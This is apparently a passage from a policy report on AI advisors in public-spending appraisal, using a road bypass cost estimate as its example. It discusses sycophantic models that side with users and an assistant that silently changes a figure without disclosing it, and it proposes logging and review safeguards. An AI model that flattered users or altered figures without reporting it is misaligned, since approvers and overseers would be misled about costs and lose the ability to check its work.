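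Whatever the cause, the choice of model strongly affected the allocations. GPT-4o gave Spanish pensions 7.9% of the budget on average, and Claude gave them 25.6%. On a budget of $390 billion, switching between them would have moved about $69 billion without any minister deciding to do so. Officials may not notice this influence. The paper describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a public budget before and after talking to a politically biased model, and their choices moved towards the model's.

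The same problem can arise in smaller ways within an appraisal. An AI drafting the bypass case might list journey times first and the quieter town centre last, or describe the loss of a wood as "limited". If officials want the AI to rank or weight such effects, they should supply the weights and state them in the business case.

The AI can still correct facts that bear on a judgement. If the business case claims that the bypass mainly helps the poorest neighbourhoods, and the map shows that it mainly serves the richest, the AI should point this out. It can also calculate how much the unpriced benefits would have to be worth to justify the cost. Suppose the bypass costs £200 million and its priced benefits are worth £180 million. Quieter streets and other unpriced benefits would then have to be worth at least £20 million, or £2,000 for each person in a town of 10,000. Officials should judge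 whether they are worth that much.

### Drafting, reviewing and changing figures

An AI that drafts for the sponsor should raise its objection early. If the team hears the objection and keeps its £100 million estimate, the AI should write the case with that figure, since the senior responsible owner is accountable for it. It should not write that the estimate is cautious, or that the team has priced every known risk, if the documents show otherwise. HM Treasury requires objective, honest and impartial advice from officials who develop proposals as well as from those who review them, so a drafting assistant should not act as the project's advocate.

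A reviewing AI works for the approver and should report a doubtful figure even if the team disagrees. It should recalculate the estimate from the base, give the approver both results and explain why they differ. It should also let the team reply. Human reviewers already have this double role. NISTA describes its reviews as a source of "support and constructive challenge" for the senior responsible owners of the projects it examines.

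In both roles, the AI should never change a figure without saying so, even when its new figure is better. Suppose a drafting assistant silently raises the bypass estimate from £100 million to £125 million. A reviewer who takes this for the team's own unadjusted estimate adds 25% again and arrives at £156 million, and the BCR drops to 1.15. The owner has also signed off a number she did not choose. When the department measures its teams' bias years later, it will attribute the AI's forecast to this team.

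Every change to a number, whether corrected arithmetic or an uplift, therefore needs an entry in the business case with the old figure, the new figure, the evidence and the name of the official who accepted it. Changes to wording need less documentation. Fourie and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from improving a document's language to contributing to its substance, and a cost estimate is part of the substance.

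The companies that make the models have published their own rules on disagreement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised. Those rules required models to avoid sycophancy, state their assumptions and "highlight possible misalignments". The last rule meant that a model should briefly point out when a conversation seemed to work against the user's longer-term goals, then respect the user's decision. OpenAI released that version into the public domain, so a department can copy and adapt its wording.

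Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should give honest opinions instead of telling people what they want to hear. It should also flag a course of action that seems mistaken, while respecting the final decision of the person it is working for.

These rules suit a team that wants a frank drafting assistant, but they suit public spending less well, because the user is the sponsor and the approver who decides whether to spend takes no part in the conversation. An assistant could follow the rules and still leave the approver unaware of the disagreement. A department should therefore instruct its drafting assistant to record in the business case any unresolved objection to a figure, with the team's answer beside it.

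## How officials respond when an AI challenges their estimate

A written objection to the bypass team's £100 million estimate does little good if the team and the approver ignore it, and it can do harm if the AI is wrong and they defer to it. Researchers have run several experiments on what people do when an AI contradicts them, but none of those described here tested officials seeking approval for a project. Many participants earned a bonus for accurate answers, and few stood to gain from a particular answer. A project team usually wants its road approved, so it would probably be less willing to change its mind than the participants were.

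### Advice that contradicts a first answer

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. In each of 160 rounds, participants gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation such as "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. On average, they moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a firm belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Someone who starts at 95% has more room to move down than someone at 60%, but the result is still evidence against the idea that confident people ignore an AI. However, these participants had no reason to defend their first answer, whereas a manager who is sure that a bypass will cost £100 million may already have told a minister so.

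In a similar experiment with reasoning questions, Sun and colleagues found that seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by roughly 6 or 7 percentage points. Their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points, also rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw how confident the model was. Adding the confidence figure did not significantly improve their accuracy. An approver who reads that an AI is "90% confident" in a £125 million estimate may likewise become too sure of it. A range of costs from finished roads is safer because the approver can check its source.

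People who started out more confident than average barely changed in accuracy or overconfidence. The model agreed with some of them, so they had nothing to revise, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the photograph experiment.

Military cadets are the closest of these samples to officials, since they train to make decisions within an institution. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. Wrong AI advice led members of the public to abandon their own answer in 9.0% of the trials analysed, and cadets in 3.9%. Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing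 was still under way, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

Training may explain the cadets' better judgement, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. The result is still a good reason to print an AI advisor's backtest record beside its forecast, so that trained officials can consider it.

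*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice also discourages people from admitting ignorance. Before the bypass team has surveyed the ground, "we don't know yet" may be the most accurate answer to a challenge, so the team needs a way to give it. In one of the paper's experiments, people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. If officials behave the same way, they will consult an optional advisor least on the projects where an error would cost most.

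### The appeal of an agreeable AI

Officials may like an advisor without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A staff survey therefore won't show whether an advisor changes estimates, so a department has to compare the estimates before and after each challenge.

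In a survey, users may even prefer the wrong system. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those whose AI took their side came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and rated its answers 9% higher. The version of the paper published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility. Because these participants cared about being right, they resemble a project team more than people guessing strangers' ages do. However, a quarrel, unlike a project, has no final cost that could prove one side wrong.

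Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer to 81.9% of questions. The figure was 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. But when 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with these versions, they rated the accurate one lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average trust score was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the model without special instructions.

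Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version. They lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the ordinary model, though the evidence for a difference weakened once Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of tests they had run. A loss of confidence could be useful in an appraisal. If the bypass team kept its £100 million estimate but widened its range from £95–105 million to £90–130 million, the approver would have a better idea of the risk.

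Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on personal dilemmas, suggests that expression matters. In it, 121 people saw three AI advisors and were asked which they would rather consult. The most popular, with 40% of choices, appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. It beat the advisor that agreed on both counts by about 8 percentage points. Choosing an advisor is easier than following its advice, and deciding whether to take a promotion that would mean less time with the children is very different from setting a road budget. Still, there is no harm in beginning a challenge with what the team wants. For the bypass team, that is a finished road, which the town could wait years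 for if the budget ran out halfway.

### AI as devil's advocate in a group

Several people contribute to a business case, and each knows something the others don't. The geologist has seen the ground, and the lawyer knows which landowner will refuse to sell. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to pick the best of three candidates for a university post. Here too, each member held facts that the others lacked. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI summarised the online discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to agree too quickly. The researchers did not tell it which candidate was best.

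All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without an AI (32.6%). With an AI, 26 of 46 did so (56.5%), and the number was the same whether it wrote to everyone or to each member privately. The experiment can't show how much of this large improvement came from the AI playing devil's advocate and how much from its summaries and reminders. Some of it may also reflect greater agreement, because only a unanimous vote could count as correct and groups with an AI were more likely to vote unanimously. Members of a correct group each earned a bonus, so they had good reason to share what they knew, whereas an engineer who knows about peat under the bypass may have a reason not to mention it.

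Rank can also keep people quiet. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told them the seniors would decide part of the junior's pay. An AI posted a counterargument about every eight messages. Satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, but juniors felt no safer speaking up. The researchers did not measure whether the groups made better decisions.

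*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 96 people, in which juniors could privately send objections to an AI that reworded them and posted them as its own. The juniors participated more in the discussion but felt less safe and less satisfied. An AI advisor should therefore raise objections based on its own evidence rather than relay a junior engineer's doubts. Junior engineers need a confidential way to raise those doubts with the reviewer themselves.

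### What a challenge should contain

The team should record its own cost range before it sees the AI's forecast, so that the department can measure how far each challenge shifts the team's estimate, much as the researchers did in the photograph experiment. When the AI challenges an estimate, it should show the team's figure next to the corrected one, along with the finished projects the correction is based on. It should also tell the team what evidence would change the forecast, because otherwise the team can only give in or ignore the challenge.

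The team should answer in writing and name the official responsible, which would satisfy the accountability principle of Fourie and colleagues. Accepting the AI's challenge should take as much effort as rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If the bypass team had to write a justification for rejecting £110 million but could accept it with one click, a busy official might accept it despite good evidence against it.

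A challenge to the bypass case might use the £110 million forecast based on past roads, assuming the AI's own forecast of £125 million has not yet proved more accurate in backtests.

> **Bypass, full business case: question about the cost.** Records of past roads suggest that £100 million is more likely than not to be too little for this road. Your estimate is a £92 million base plus £8 million contingency, which gives a BCR of 1.8. Adding the average overrun of 20% to the base instead gives a forecast of £110 million and a BCR of 1.6. Of 202 British roads, half overran their base estimates by no more than 18%, which would mean £109 million here, and four in five by no more than 37%, or £126 million. The annex lists the estimated and final costs of the closest matches, six bypasses on similar ground. Their groundworks took nine months on average, and you allow six. The forecast would fall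 if a survey showed firm ground along the whole route and most of the six bypasses had no such survey, or if you had a fixed price that includes drainage. It would rise if there were peat on the route or major exclusions in the contractor's quotation. In a backtest on 125 roads, this method was 2 percentage points too low on average, but forecasts for single roads were often 20 or 30 points out. Your answer is due by 14 May. You can accept £110 million, propose another figure, keep £100 million, or explain what you do not yet know and when you will know it. Your answer should give your main evidence in a sentence or two and name the official responsible. The approver will see it with this note.

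The team might reply that its survey has a borehole every 50 metres and that four of the six bypasses had no survey. An approver can check both claims. A reply that the team "remains confident in its estimate" adds no evidence, and the approver should treat the question as unanswered.

Each full note challenging an estimate could take a team several hours to answer properly. If the AI sent 40 of them about one business case, the team would start to answer without thinking. The AI should send full notes only about figures that could change a decision.

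### Whether the author or the approver should see it first

An appraisal's author can often settle an AI's challenge in minutes. If the AI has missed the second volume of the ground survey, for example, the author can point to it before anyone in the Treasury doubts the project. But if nobody else sees the challenge, the author can also suppress it.

Sending the AI's challenge to the approver first ensures that they see it, but gives them only one side of the argument. People tend to become more confident in an answer after an AI gives it, so the approver may settle on the AI's figure of £110 million before the team's explanation arrives.

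The experiment with the hiring groups gives weak support for sending the same message to the author and the approver. Private and shared messages worked equally well, but participants rated the AI that wrote to everyone higher on seven of eight questions. Some who received private messages disliked that the AI told each member something different. However, each hiring group consisted of three equals with a common goal, while an author and an approver have different jobs.

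It is probably best to send the challenge to the author first, with perhaps five working days to answer, and then send both the challenge and the answer to the approver automatically. If the author misses the deadline, the approver gets the challenge alone. This adds a week's delay and some extra reading. Signs of strategic misrepresentation should go to the author and the approver at the same time.

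This record should begin when the team submits a draft for checking. If it began with the first rough calculation, engineers might stop asking the AI about figures they were unsure of, and the department would lose the easiest chance to correct them.

### Lowering the estimate to offset an uplift

A sponsor who knows that a reviewer will add 20% can submit a lower figure. Park cites this as an argument Jenner made against reference class forecasting in 2016, but does not report anyone observing it. Edinburgh's tram planners instead argued for a smaller uplift.

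If the tactic became common, it would spoil the records as well as the estimates. Suppose that roads honestly estimated at £100 million cost £120 million, so the uplift is 20%. Every sponsor then starts to submit whatever figure will come to £100 million after the uplift, and the department recalculates the uplift from each new set of overruns:

| Round | Uplift | Submitted estimate | Estimate after uplift | Actual cost | Recorded overrun |
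|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £83 million | £100 million | £120 million | 44% |
| 2 | 44% | £69 million | £100 million | £120 million | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | £58 million | £100 million | £120 million | 107% |

The uplift keeps growing without making the estimates more accurate. It affects only an honest team, whose £100 million estimate would become £173 million in the third round. In practice, somebody would surely notice a £58 million estimate for the bypass long before then, but a milder version of the same pattern could be hard to see.

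Whenever the uplift changes, a department can check whether sponsors are cutting their base estimates to offset it. If the uplift rises from 20% to 30%, a sponsor who wants the same total has to cut the base estimate by about 8%. A drop of that size in estimated costs per kilometre, with no fall in construction prices, would be good evidence that this is happening. The department can counter it by forecasting from actual costs per kilometre instead of the submitted figure, though teams with unusual routes will then have to spend time explaining why the forecast does not fit.

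### Spending contingency because it exists

Park attributes to Winch the concern that available contingency gets spent, but again reports no observed case. Projects don't always spend it all. The median British transport project in Park's sample finished below an estimate that included contingency, and the Australian road authority's projects did too, on average. Some of those projects might have cost even less with smaller budgets, so the figures don't rule out wasteful spending.

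The Treasury usually counters this by keeping contingency funds outside the project team's control. An AI can help by comparing each request for money with the risks in the business case. If the bypass team asks for £2 million for bad ground, for example, the AI can check whether the ground survey had already found the problem and the base estimate already covered it. Waiting for approval can delay work, though, and if a construction crew that costs £40,000 a day waits ten days for a decision, the delay costs £400,000. Project managers should therefore be free to spend small amounts, perhaps up to £250,000, without asking.

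### Rewording the case and choosing the tool

A team that can run the AI reviewer as often as it likes may keep changing the wording until the objection goes away. The experiments with AI-polished text suggest this could work, but they are not evidence that sponsors are doing it.

Officials can get a lower forecast by rewording their draft, even if no style of writing lowers forecasts on average, because the AI's forecasts vary from one run to the next. Suppose its forecasts for the bypass average £125 million, with a standard deviation of £5 million between drafts. The lowest of ten forecasts will be about £117 million on average, although nothing about the road has changed.

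The approver can prevent this by having the AI forecast from a fixed form that contains only facts, such as length, number of bridges, ground conditions and contract type. The system should also record every run, so that a team can't present its tenth result as its first. However, the form leaves out useful details its designers didn't expect, and somebody has to check that the entries are true. Teams should still have unlimited use of the AI to check arithmetic and find missing items, because repeated attempts at these tasks improve the case.

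A sponsor could also try several AI tools and report the most favourable forecast. If three tools' cost forecasts are right on average and their independent errors have a standard deviation of £10 million, the lowest forecast will on average be about £8.5 million too low. Experiments have found that people prefer agreeable systems, which makes this plausible, but the participants weren't choosing a tool to get a project approved. It could happen even without intent to mislead, if a department let project teams pick the advisor they found most helpful.

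The approving authority should choose the AI tool and version before teams begin their business cases, and ask teams to declare any other tools they used. The drawback is that one system's errors then affect every project.

### One model that drafts and reviews

If the same model writes a business case and then reviews it, the review may miss what the draft left out. Suppose a model overlooks drainage costs in 10% of cases. A reviewer that overlooked them equally often, but independently, would leave the omission undetected in 1% of cases. If the reviewer always overlooked them in the same cases as the drafter, the figure would stay at 10%, and the estimate would look checked even though the review had caught none of these omissions.

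A second company's model will probably fall between these extremes. The department should measure the overlap before paying for a second model. It could take 50 finished business cases, remove one known cost from each, and count how many omissions both models miss.

Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If two independent models each flag 10% of sound figures, together they will flag 19%. A spreadsheet that applies the recorded overrun to the base estimate is a simpler safeguard for the total cost. It can't detect the missing drainage, but its result doesn't depend on what the models overlook. For the largest projects, an engineer who has not seen the AI's review should also check the main quantities, which might take several days.

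### One error across a whole programme

In the earlier example of a programme of 25 unrelated roads at £100 million each, overruns average 22%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. This time, the AI forecasts an average overrun of only 12%.

For a single road, a budget that the AI rates as having an 80% chance of being enough has about a 69% chance. But if the department relies on the AI to set one shared reserve for all 25 roads, it will hold about £426 million, while overruns will average £550 million. The reserve will then have about a 20% chance of being enough, instead of the intended 80%. The AI makes the same error on every road, so pooling doesn't cancel it. If 25 separate teams had each been wrong by about 10 points in random directions, their errors would typically have added up to around £50 million, compared with £250 million for the AI.

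A model's forecasts can err in one direction, as Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found for share returns in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*. Language models' forecasts were too optimistic, their ranges were too narrow, and they extended recent trends even though returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The same errors may not occur with road costs, but an advisor that extended trends in this way after three years of falling asphalt prices would make every road in the programme look too cheap.

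Officials may be less likely to catch a mistaken challenge if the advisor is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera of research on automated systems, which found that people made more errors through over-reliance when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A department can counter this by including a few wrong challenges in training exercises, though this would take some staff time. It should not include them in live business cases, where a team might act on one.

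The most useful precaution is to apply the simple uplift to all 25 roads as well and compare the two averages. If the gap between the methods varies by about 20 points from road to road, the average gap across 25 roads is accurate to within about 8 points, so the department could detect a difference of 10 points years before any road opened. The comparison takes little work, but it can't show which method is wrong. Someone has to investigate that, and until they find out, the department may need to hold up to £250 million more in reserve, which it can't spend on other roads.
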